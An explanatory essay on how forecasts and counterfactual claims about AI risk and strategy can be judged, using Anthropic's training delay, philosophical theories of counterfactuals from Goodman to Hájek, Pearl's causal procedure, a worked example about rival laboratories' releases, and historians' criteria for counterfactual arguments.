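# Judging forecasts and counterfactual claims about AI risk and strategy

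## What forecasts and counterfactual claims assert

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability attached. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Historians and governments rely on both, and scholars have long argued over whether anyone can call such claims right or wrong as they would a date or a measurement. The same argument now arises in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where much of the advice to companies and governments rests on claims that nobody can check directly.

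One counterfactual claim is that AI would have advanced more slowly without certain laboratories. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he partly concedes the claim about his own company, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He defends the company with another counterfactual claim, that the overall risk from AI is lower with a carefully run laboratory than without it. Whether an engineer worried about AI risk should work at Anthropic depends on which effect is larger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the trade-off is a poor one.

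Another claim concerns how much time a delay gains. Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. He called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press story, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead estimates how far the pause pushes back dangerous capabilities. In a model of AI progress from his group, the AI Futures Project, the median is two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is this short because research continues while the training run waits. In the same model, a laboratory that waited 14 days before using each new system for AI research, throughout the period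 of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Lifland therefore prefers waiting periods to a late training run, and wants longer ones, though this advice depends on the estimates.

The remaining claim is that AI will cause a catastrophe this century with some stated probability, say 10%. Many people leave the number out. For example, the host of the blog Noahpinion, introducing Fist and Khan's essay *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, sees a "substantial chance" that AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two. But the number affects what we should do. Suppose AI has a probability p of causing a loss L, and slowing it down would remove a fraction f of that probability but forgo medicines and wealth worth C. Slowing down is worthwhile only if f × p × L is greater than C, so changing p from one in ten to one in a million will usually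 reverse the recommendation. The inequality needs both a forecast, p, and something very like a counterfactual, f, which is a claim about what a choice would change. Fist and Khan try to rely less on p by recommending preparations that would have little downside if the risks turned out to be overblown.

### Two kinds of "if"

Philosophers call the "if" part of a conditional claim its antecedent. The antecedent of a counterfactual can be true, despite the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who says that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now, and offers this as evidence that Jones did swallow arsenic. In arguments about AI strategy, such as those about what would have happened if Anthropic did not exist, the antecedent is nearly always false and everyone knows it.

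A sentence about what would have happened is easy to confuse with a different sort of conditional. The standard pair of examples concerns Lee Harvey Oswald, who shot President Kennedy in 1963:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered should accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," because it holds the murder fixed and concerns only who committed it. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is about what would have happened that day without Oswald's shot. If Oswald acted alone, Kennedy would have survived the day, and the second sentence is false.

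Claims about who built an AI system are easy to confuse with claims about what would have happened without its builder. GPT-4 exists, so if OpenAI did not build it, someone else did. It does not follow that if OpenAI had not built GPT-4, someone else would have built an equivalent model by the same date. That claim needs evidence about other companies' money, staff and plans, which the existence of GPT-4 does not provide.

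Lifland's estimate of two to three days falls between a forecast and a counterfactual. It compares a future with the pause to a future without it, and only one of them will happen. By 2028 the same estimate will be a claim about how the past would have gone. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow describes the same change in the records of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Officials had expectations about how Moscow would respond to different actions by Washington, and those expectations became historical counterfactuals as time passed.

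### What a probability might mean

The 10% in a catastrophe forecast can mean several things. It can be a frequency, the share of similar cases in which the outcome occurs over a long run. It can be a physical chance, a tendency in the thing itself that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as a radium atom's chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. It can be a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. Or it can measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, as when a geologist says that, given the seismological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) treats frequency and physical chance as versions of one physical concept and notes that philosophers dispute which concepts are basic, or even intelligible.

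The usual axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that no probability be negative, that a certain outcome have probability 1, and that the probability of getting one of several mutually exclusive outcomes equal the sum of their probabilities. They put almost no limits on which probabilities a forecaster starts with.

What counts as a mistake in a probability claim depends on how the claim is read. Reading it as a frequency requires a class of similar cases, because this century happens only once, and people will disagree about which cases belong in the class. Reading it as a physical chance is open to Amodei's complaint that people wrongly picture AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster, when the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. If "10%" reports only the speaker's credence, the sentence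 is true whenever the speaker is sincere, even if they have no basis for the number. If it describes how strongly the evidence supports the outcome, the speaker can already be wrong about what the current evidence supports. People also disagree about which reading suits AI catastrophe.

### False, badly supported, or harmful

Critics of a forecast or counterfactual claim often fail to separate three complaints: that the claim is false, that its author had poor grounds for it at the time, whether or not it is true, and that people who rely on it will act worse, or no better, than they would without it.

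President Kennedy's belief about the Cuban missile crisis drew all three complaints. Kennedy thought that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent missiles to Cuba because he doubted Kennedy's resolve, and would not have sent them if Kennedy had stood firmer at the Bay of Pigs or over Berlin. Lebow argues that no evidence supported this belief when former officials and scholars made it conventional wisdom, and that it did damage by helping to shape later policy, including the American intervention in Vietnam. Evidence from the Gorbachev years suggested instead that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve and kept the shipment secret because he feared the American navy would stop it.

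The charge that the belief was poorly supported looks the firmest of these, because it depends only on the record of what people knew. The charge that the belief was false depends on a reading of Khrushchev's motives, and Lebow concedes that years of work in the archives of four countries produced no hard evidence of motive for some key decisions. The charge that the belief did harm is itself a counterfactual claim that American policy would have gone better without it.

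A well-supported forecast can turn out false in much smaller matters too. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told their subjects about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. A physician who predicts that the man will survive has good grounds. Suppose that he dies, and that a hospital porter, whom Baron and Hershey did not include, had predicted his death because the operation fell on the thirteenth. The porter's forecast came true, but that doesn't change the grounds that he and the physician had the day before.

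People often let the result of a decision change how they rate it, even when they already know everything relevant that the decision maker knew. This is called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the decision and the odds were the same. The sample was tiny, and each student rated both versions at separate points. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would tend to shrink the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, found the effect again.

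Hindsight bias distorts the probability instead. After the patient dies, the 8% itself starts to look wrong, as though anybody should have seen the death coming. The classic experiments date from 1975 and are described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False reports also had this effect. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who did not know the result. Across 24 such comparisons, students told of an outcome always rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed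 to matter. People found it much more relevant that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" when they believed the British had won.

In a further experiment, Fischhoff told subjects to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. People's memories of their own forecasts also shift toward the known outcome. Bernstein et al. (2016) describe a study in which people forecast the events of President Nixon's trip to China and later tried to recall their forecasts. Some who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely remembered having thought it likely.

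Outcomes still provide some evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that an outsider who does not know what a decision maker knew can reasonably infer something about the decision from its result. When a space shuttle is lost, for example, it is sensible to suspect a bad decision until an inquiry shows otherwise. Outsiders are often in this position with AI companies, because they do not see the companies' internal evidence. There is little need for this inference when a forecaster has published their reasons, because readers can judge those directly.

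### The sceptic and the reply

A sceptic can accept all these distinctions and still deny that the claims are factual. The sceptic argues that a claim can be criticised as a factual error only if some possible observation would count against it, and nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic was never founded. Probabilities for single events raise the same problem. A forecaster who gave a catastrophe a 10% chance can reply, if it happens, that one-in-ten events do happen, and if it doesn't, that the forecast was that it probably wouldn't. Fischhoff makes this point about nuclear war. Someone may say that the chance of one in the 1960s was nil, 7% or 98.6%, and nobody can prove them wrong, because the fact that no war happened rules out only an estimate of 100%.

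The sceptic also has evidence about where such claims come from. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist had Ronald Reagan not been president. Conservatives tended to say that it probably would, and liberals that it probably would not. Tetlock (2015) reports in *Counterfactual History* that the answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have served as an item in a test of ideology. Both camps agree that Reagan nearly died in 1981, but they disagree about what would have followed had he died, which nobody can observe. Tetlock compares this to running experiments in which the experimenter always invents the control group's data. Yet the people who make these claims feel that they are stating facts. The sceptic will add that the man who argues that Anthropic made AI safer helped to found Anthropic. On this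 view, such claims express taste or allegiance, and anyone who calls one false is declaring support for the other side.

The opposing position is that anyone who rejects counterfactuals and forecasts must also reject most of what they call facts. "Suzy's stone broke the window" roughly means that the window would have stayed whole if she had not thrown the stone. Philosophers have found cases where this simple analysis fails, but even its critics accept that causes and counterfactuals are closely tied. Calling a glass fragile also makes a counterfactual claim, that it would break if someone dropped it. Causal claims imply predictions too. If frozen air-pressure probes helped to bring down Air France flight 447, then replacing such probes should make crashes rarer. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as a parlour game, but Lebow points out that he used one himself. Carr wrote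 that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

Lebow concludes that factual and counterfactual arguments differ in degree and not in kind, and some of his cases involve measurement. For example, the historian Jay Winter set out to estimate how many British men of each age the First World War had killed. He took death rates from life-insurance records, projected from the previous decade what they would have been in 1914–18 without a war, and subtracted those figures from the actual rates. The result looks like an ordinary historical statistic, but it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the war.

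Even the news that Anthropic "delayed" a training run makes a counterfactual claim, that the run would otherwise have begun in November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the November date. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the commentator believes that the company did postpone something.

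A sceptic can still doubt counterfactual claims about the fall of the Soviet Union or the founding of an AI company, because they lack the many similar cases or testable physics that support claims about insurance tables and air-pressure probes. When a member of Tetlock's audience objected that all claims about cause and effect rest on counterfactuals, Tetlock agreed, but answered that the disciplines that made rapid progress on causes were those that could explain an aircraft's probes, not those that study the outbreak of the First World War. The similarity between the two kinds of claim may make the historical ones more respectable, or it may only show how much written history rests on guesses.

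The philosopher Ernest Adams fits neither camp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, he denied that conditionals are true or false but thought they could be justified or unjustified. In his 1970 version of the Oswald pair, he called "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today" justified and "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy is alive today" unjustified. If he was right, a counterfactual about Anthropic can't be false, but someone can still lack good grounds for asserting it. The sceptic will then ask what makes grounds good if nobody can ever confirm them by observing what would have happened.

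## What makes a counterfactual claim true or false

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that a counterfactual is true when its antecedent (the "if" part), the laws of nature and the right background facts together entail its consequent (the "then" part). One of his examples was an unstruck match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but striking a match does not by itself guarantee a flame. The match also has to be dry, the room has to contain oxygen, and the laws of chemistry have to hold.

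On this account, people who disagree about a counterfactual can argue about ordinary facts. Showing that the match was wet refutes the claim that it would have lit if struck, even though nobody struck it. This partly answers the sceptic, who thought that only observing the other world could count against such a claim.

It is hard to say which background facts to keep. We can't keep all the actual ones, because one of them is that the match did not light. Dropping only the facts that logically contradict the antecedent is not enough, since a match can be struck and stay unlit without contradiction. Someone could then keep the fact that it stayed unlit and conclude that, if it had been struck, it would have been wet. Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that are cotenable with the antecedent, meaning those that would still hold if it were true. For example, there would still have been oxygen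 in the room, but the room would not have stayed dark. This definition is circular because it uses counterfactuals to explain counterfactuals. To know whether the match would have lit, we must first know whether it would still have been dry. Goodman found no way to avoid this.

The circularity defeats the definition, but it is less of a problem when criticizing particular claims. For example, the claim that a rival would have matched GPT-4 by the same date assumes that the rival would have had the same money and the same confidence in large models without OpenAI's example. A critic who finds that the rival's investors invested because of OpenAI's results has a good argument that the rival's funding is not cotenable with the antecedent.

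According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists now think that the conversation helps determine which facts we hold fixed when we judge a counterfactual. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two claims from W. V. Quine: that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and that if he had been in charge, he would have used catapults. The first is natural in a discussion of Caesar's brutality, and the second in a discussion of the weapons he chose. One person could assert the first and another the second without disagreeing about Caesar or Korea.

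### The closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 replaced Goodman's list of background facts with a comparison of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. Roughly, a counterfactual is true when its consequent is true in the worlds most like ours among those where the antecedent is true. If kangaroos had no tails, Lewis wrote, they would topple over. There are possible worlds where tailless kangaroos get about on crutches, but those differ from ours more than they need to. His exact condition is that some world where antecedent and consequent are both true is closer to ours than any world where the antecedent is true and the consequent false. (If the antecedent is impossible, the counterfactual is trivially true.)

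This explains why adding a detail can change whether a counterfactual is true. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true, but "if I had struck the match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because the extra condition makes us consider more distant worlds. It also explains why chains of counterfactuals can fail. Stalnaker's example was J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely patriotic head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor, because the second step is about an American Hoover. Arguments about AI strategy often chain counterfactuals in the same way, for example by claiming that without a certain company there would have been less of a race, and that with less of a race there would have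 been more safety research. The second claim may be true if regulation had slowed the race but false if the race had been slower because a safety-minded company never existed.

Whether a counterfactual is true then depends on which worlds count as similar to ours. Lewis at first meant ordinary overall resemblance, but in 1975 Kit Fine gave a case where that produces the wrong answer. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, he never pressed it, and our world never has a nuclear war. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. But a world where he presses the button and a short circuit stops the signal is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so judging by overall resemblance makes the sentence false. By the same reasoning, claims that a different choice would have caused a catastrophe would very rarely be true, because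 a catastrophe changes so much.

Lewis replied in 1979 with an order of priorities for judging similarity:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches ours exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance in particular facts, even facts that matter greatly to us.

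In the closest world by these standards, history matches ours until shortly before Nixon acts. A tiny violation of law, perhaps a few neurons firing differently, makes him press the button, and the missiles then launch according to the ordinary laws. A second small violation could stop the signal, but the later world would still only roughly resemble ours, since Nixon would remember pressing the button and the wire would be slightly warm. Rough resemblance counts for almost nothing, so it doesn't make up for the extra violation.

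Lewis's recipe of leaving the past alone, making a small change late and letting things run is close to what a careful person does anyway, but it doesn't fit every case. Suppose a friend invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" sounds right, yet it assumes the coin would still have landed heads, even though the toss came after the point where the two histories diverge. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that the recipe also fails for many ordinary irreversible processes, where it does not make later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. The philosopher G. Lee Bowie objected more generally that any such priorities must be so complicated that nobody could justify them except by the counterfactuals they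 were meant to explain. If he is right, the account has the same circularity Goodman found, and the priorities describe our judgements without providing an independent test of them.

### Is there always a fact about what would have happened?

Lewis and Stalnaker disagreed about cases where different possible worlds seem tied for most similar to the actual one. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would they both have been French or both Italian? Lewis thought that neither kind of world is more similar to ours, so both answers are false. Stalnaker accepted conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any possible antecedent and any outcome, either the outcome would have happened or it would not have. He treated the composers as a case of vagueness, in which each way of making "similar" precise gives one answer or the other and nothing settles which way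 is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* sets out a strong argument for Stalnaker's view, using a fair coin that nobody ever flips. Most people say that if someone had flipped it, there is a 50% probability that it would have landed heads and a 50% probability that it would have landed tails. The two claims can't both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is 50% plus 50%, or 100%. If Lewis is right, both claims are false and each should get a probability of zero.

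A story that Stalnaker himself told counts against the principle. Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and a thief runs off with it before they see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. One of them is right, though they will never know which. In a second version, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Here it is much less tempting to say that one of them must be right. If one of them is, some fact about the world makes him right, and it is hard to say what that fact could be. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* accepts the principle along with its unwelcome consequences, which include the falsity of physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all the others.

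### Chance and the word "would"

In the book draft *Most Counterfactuals are False*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that nearly everyone who uses a counterfactual makes the same mistake, which is to treat a chancy outcome as settled. If a process is chancy, nothing settles how it would have turned out. So if a coin would have had some chance of landing tails, it is false that it would have landed heads. According to quantum mechanics, almost everything has some chance of going differently. There is even a minute chance that a person who jumps will not come down, so on Hájek's view it is false to say that someone would have come down if they had jumped.

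Hájek argues against the natural view that a claim about what would have happened is true if the outcome had a high enough chance. Take a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads, and suppose that someone had tossed it 100 million times. If a high chance is enough, the first toss would have landed heads, and so would each of the others. Together, these claims entail that every toss would have landed heads. But the chance of that is only about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule the coin would not have landed heads every time. To avoid the contradiction, we have to deny either that a high chance makes "would" true or that "A would have happened" and "B would have happened" together entail "both would have happened". Hájek keeps the rule for combining claims and rejects the rule about high chances.

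He also argues from the word "might". If someone had let go of a cup, it might not have fallen, because a gust of wind might have lifted it or somebody might have caught it. This seems to conflict with the claim that the cup would have fallen. He adds that determinism would not make such claims true, because "if I had jumped" covers a vast number of ways of jumping, down to the positions of the molecules, and a few of those would end strangely even under deterministic laws.

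Philosophers have answered him in several ways:

- Hannes Leitgeb lets a very high chance suffice and pays for it by giving up the rule for combining counterfactuals.
- Karen Lewis holds that remote possibilities are irrelevant in ordinary conversation, so that "would" does not cover them. Critics reply that the small chance is there whether or not anyone is talking about it.
- Keith DeRose reads "might not" as an expression of the speaker's ignorance, which is compatible with the truth of "would". Hájek objects that people would then be in no position to assert most counterfactuals, since they would be claiming knowledge they lack.
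- Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes basic, unobservable facts about what would have happened, which he calls counterfacts.
- Mellor (2018), in *Chances and Conditionals*, denies that chances falsify counterfactuals at all, since a chance is compatible with hidden variables that settle the outcome.
- Alexander Kocurek thinks that the argument shows only that most counterfactuals are unsettled, much as it may be unsettled today whether a coin will land heads tomorrow.

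Stefánsson's counterfacts allow counterfactuals to be true but give a critic nothing to investigate. Kocurek's comparison with claims about the future seems more promising, because few people would call "the cup will fall" false merely because a gust of wind might prevent it. But Hájek, discussing lotteries, points out a difference between claims about the future and counterfactuals. We can wait to see whether a ticket loses, but waiting will never tell us what would have happened in a lottery that nobody held.

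The dispute matters little for everyday purposes. In a later paper, *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek (2025) grants that "if the cup had been released, it would have fallen" is approximately true, as it is approximately true that France is hexagonal. Claims about AI companies are harder to defend as approximations. The chance that a rival laboratory would not have built the same system within a year is far higher than the chance of a person tunnelling through the floor. It may be 30%, which is too high to ignore in any ordinary conversation. An unqualified "would have" about such a matter is therefore usually an overstatement, whichever side of the philosophical dispute is right.

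### What "would probably have" adds

The remedy is to state the probability in the claim. Hájek concedes the truth of "if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, very probably nobody else would have", and he allows that someone else would fairly likely have found relativity if Einstein had not. "Somebody else might have written it" does not contradict "very probably nobody would have". The argument from coin tosses also fails against such claims, because each event on a long list can be highly probable even when it is improbable that all of them happen.

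His 2025 paper also gives such claims a truth condition. "If A had happened, C would have had probability p" is true when

ch<sub>t</sub>(C | A) = p

where ch<sub>t</sub> is the physical chance at a time t, and the bar means "given". The time is a fork, when things could still have gone either way with respect to A. It should come shortly before A, so that most of history stays as it was, but not so shortly that A needs a violent jolt. In the Nixon case Hájek pictures the president approaching the button normally, rather than lunging at it in the last second. The fork time is somewhat vague and can vary with the conversation. On this account a plain "would" is the special case where p is 1.

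A claim of this kind can still be false because its number is wrong. It can also lack a definite truth value. "If someone had tossed the coin" does not specify how the coin is tossed, and a feeble toss an inch above the table may not give heads a chance of one half. Claims about companies face a bigger problem. Hájek suspects that free actions have no chances, because people can make the frequency of their own actions whatever they like. If so, no physical chance attaches to a chief executive's decision to release a product.

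The alternative is to read the number as a credence. Ernest Adams proposed that the assertability of a counterfactual corresponds to the speaker's credence in the consequent given the antecedent, before learning that the antecedent was false. Hájek (2014) distinguishes this conditional credence from the probability that a "would" claim is true. In his view, the claim that the unflipped coin would have landed heads is false and so deserves almost no credence, even though the probability of heads given a flip is one half.

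The readings are compatible when the speaker does not know what the chance was. If someone thinks it was either 0.7 or 0.1, depending on a fact they are unsure of, the sensible number to give is an average of the two, weighted by their credence in each. That estimate can be well or badly supported, and it would change if they learned the fact.

### Updating, intervening and predicting

Adams's rule uses the speaker's credence from before the antecedent turned out false, which throws away whatever came to light later. The friend who says that you would have won the bet is relying on the toss. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a procedure that keeps this kind of evidence. It needs a causal model, which is a list of the relevant variables with a statement of how each depends on others. It has three steps:

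1. Update on what happened. Use everything known about the actual course of events to revise the probabilities of the background conditions.
2. Set the antecedent by intervention. Cut the links from the antecedent to its usual causes and simply give it the supposed value.
3. Predict. Work out the consequences in the altered model, using the revised probabilities.

The second step prevents us from reasoning backwards from the antecedent to its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thrill-seeker, not suicidal, who sits on the edge of a roof and then steps back. One can say that if he had jumped, he would have died, or that if he had jumped, he would have set up a net first and so lived. Both claims sound reasonable, but only the first supposes the jump while leaving everything before it unchanged. Similarly, someone may say that if a laboratory had held back its new system,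 that would have been because its tests had found a danger, and its rivals would have found the same danger and held back too. This claim is about what a decision to hold back would have revealed, so the laboratory can't use it to judge what holding back would achieve. Conditional and interventional forecasts differ in the same way. Climate scientists use interventionist counterfactuals, like the first claim about the thrill-seeker, to estimate how far climate change is responsible for extreme weather.

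Suppose that laboratory A released a powerful new system, and that laboratory B released a similar one soon afterwards. Would B have released its system within the year if A had not? Everything turns on whether B was ready when A released. The model uses these probabilities:

| | B ready | B not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before A's release | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B follows quickly after A releases | 0.9 | 0.2 |
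| B releases within the year if A does not | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The first step is to update on the fact that B followed quickly. The probability that B was ready and followed quickly is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that it was unready and followed quickly is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. So the probability that B was ready, given what it did, is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. The second step sets A's release to "no" while leaving B's readiness as it was. The third predicts B's behaviour:

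0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.1 ≈ 0.59

A forecast made beforehand of what B would do if A held back would have used the original 0.5 probability that B was ready, giving 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. The answer differs only because B's quick release was evidence that it was ready. If B had not followed quickly, that probability would have fallen to 0.11 and the answer to about 0.17.

In this model, B's chance of releasing without A was 0.7 if B was ready and 0.1 if it was not, and the 0.59 is a credence that averages over the two. The claim "B would probably have released within the year anyway" is therefore true if B was ready and false if it was not, which someone could check in B's files. On the evidence, the claim is about 82% likely to be true.

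### Where a critic could attack the 0.59

One assumption is that B was ready before A's release. If A published its methods and B copied them in a hurry, B's quick release is only weak evidence of how close B was beforehand. Dated training runs and internal test results would help settle this.

The model also assumes that A's decision did not depend on B's readiness, but A may have released because it had heard that B was about to. If A was twice as likely to release when B was ready, then A's release was itself evidence of B's readiness, and the updating step should include it. The probability that B was ready then rises to 0.9, and the final answer rises to 0.64. Emails from A's management could help establish whether B's readiness influenced A's decision.

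A critic might instead dispute the 0.2, arguing that unready companies often rush something out when a rival embarrasses them. If the true figure is 0.6, B's quick release is only weak evidence that it was ready, and the answer drops to 0.46. The record of earlier hurried releases and any signs that B's system was unfinished would be relevant here.

The figures of 0.7 and 0.1 are the hardest to check, because they are also claims about what B would do in a situation that did not arise. This is Goodman's circle again, but it is less serious here because a critic can bring evidence from similar cases, such as how long companies have delayed releasing finished systems when no competitor was pressing them. If the 0.7 should be 0.4, the answer falls to about 0.35.

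The remaining assumption is that, once we know whether B was ready, its quick response to A is no further evidence of what it would have done without A. That may be wrong. An impatient chief executive would make B quick in both situations, while a company that moves only when a rival moves would be quick in one and slow in the other. We can't tell from the table alone which describes B. Among ready companies, 90% follow quickly and 70% would release unprompted, so between 60% and 70% would do both. Among unready companies, between 0% and 10% would do both. These limits put the probability that B would have released quickly without A between about 0.55 and 0.73. Statistics on other companies' releases would not narrow this range by themselves, because we can't observe the same company both with and without a rival's release. Evidence about B's character and plans might. The whole range is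 above 0.40, so a critic who accepts the table must also accept that B's quick release raised the probability.

### What is factual and what is chosen

Whether B had a working system on the day A released is a matter of fact, and so are B's plans, budget and test dates. Evidence can also show how often companies in B's position release without a competitor, though that evidence will be thinner. The arithmetic is either right or wrong. But none of this determines which counterfactual to ask about.

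"If A had not released" could mean that A waited a month, that it kept the system private for good, or that it withheld the product but published the research. Publishing the research might have helped an unready B catch up, so the 0.1 would no longer apply. The speaker also chooses the point of divergence. If history changes in the week before the release, B's readiness stays as it was. If it changes two years earlier, so that A never starts the project, B might have hired different people and raised less money, and its actual readiness is no longer cotenable with the antecedent. The speaker must also choose what to hold fixed after the divergence, such as the behaviour of other laboratories or B's luck in its final tests. The bet on the coin shows that people sometimes hold later luck fixed, but Lewis's priorities do not specify when to do so.

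These choices depend on what the speaker wants to know, so they are not arbitrary. Someone deciding whether to delay a finished system needs the late divergence, and someone deciding whether to found a laboratory needs the early one. A critic can object when a speaker changes the choice partway through an argument. For example, B's readiness may show that A's release made little difference that year. Using it to defend the founding of A moves the divergence back to a time when B's readiness may have depended on A.

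## Standards for claims about how history would have gone

Many historians refuse to discuss how the past might have gone. A. J. P. Taylor held that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen, and the philosopher Michael Oakeshott called counterfactual history "the complete rejection of history". According to the political scientist Jack Levy's summary in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), E. H. Carr objected that people who write such history pick their turning points arbitrarily, invent what happens next, and tend to arrive at a past that suits their politics.

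Max Weber wrote in 1905 that to find the real causal connections between events, "we construct unreal ones". The claim that the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War, for example, is partly a claim about what would have happened without it. James Fearon made the same point to political scientists in 1991. A researcher with hundreds of cases can compare those that had the supposed cause with those that lacked it, provided that the two groups do not differ in some other way that matters. A single event has no comparison group, so researchers who disagree about which of its causes mattered most have to argue about which imagined history is most plausible.

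Levy allows one exception, the claim that something was enough to produce an outcome. This doesn't imply anything definite about what would have happened otherwise, because something else might have been enough too. But most historical explanations claim more. If Weber and Fearon are right, historians who explain events can't avoid counterfactuals. Carr's complaint about the quality of those counterfactuals still applies, and political scientists have tried to address it with rules.

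### Six criteria and the murder at Sarajevo

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments:

1. Clarity: say exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow.
2. Cotenability: spell out the principles that connect the antecedent to the consequent, and check that they are consistent with the antecedent and with each other.
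3. Minimal rewrite: choose an antecedent that alters as few well-established historical facts as possible.
4. Fit with theory: use connecting principles that agree with well-established theories.
5. Fit with statistics: use connecting principles that agree with well-established statistical generalisations.
6. Projectability: work out what else the connecting principles imply, and check those implications against other real cases.

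The claim that there would have been no world war if Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo on 28 June 1914 is too vague to judge. Levy points out that the archduke could have survived in several ways. The assassin, Gavrilo Princip, might have missed, or killed only the archduke's wife, Sophie, or never fired, or there might have been no plot at all. Austria-Hungary would almost certainly have reacted differently to Sophie's murder than to an uneventful visit. "No world war" is also unclear, since it could mean no war that summer or no war for years. A clearer version is that if the archduke's car had kept to its planned route, there would have been no general European war in 1914. Levy warns against adding much more detail, because each addition makes the whole story less probable.

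Cotenability is harder to satisfy. Most historians think that Austria-Hungary used the murder as a pretext for attacking Serbia, with German encouragement. But a government looking for a pretext may well find another. Someone who explains the war this way and also says that the archduke's survival would have prevented it needs a further assumption, perhaps that no other incident in 1914 would have served as well. That assumption is at least consistent with the archduke's survival, and he had opposed war with Serbia in earlier crises.

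The textbook example of a failure of cotenability comes from economic history. Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because Americans would have developed the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars would also have been able to build railways. Tetlock and Belkin point out that this objection prevents Fogel from using early cars to support his conclusion, but doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong. Levy suggests that the argument might be repaired by supposing that laws or political pressure blocked railways but not other technologies.

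Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, argues that the criterion goes too far if it requires the antecedent to fit the connecting principles. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. The doubling rule makes 8,000 impossible at that point, yet the counterfactual is clear, and we use the same rule to work out the answer. The argument seems right. The principles have to hold after the change, but they need not explain how it came about. Elster's objection still holds, because Fogel needed the early cars to appear after the railways had been removed.

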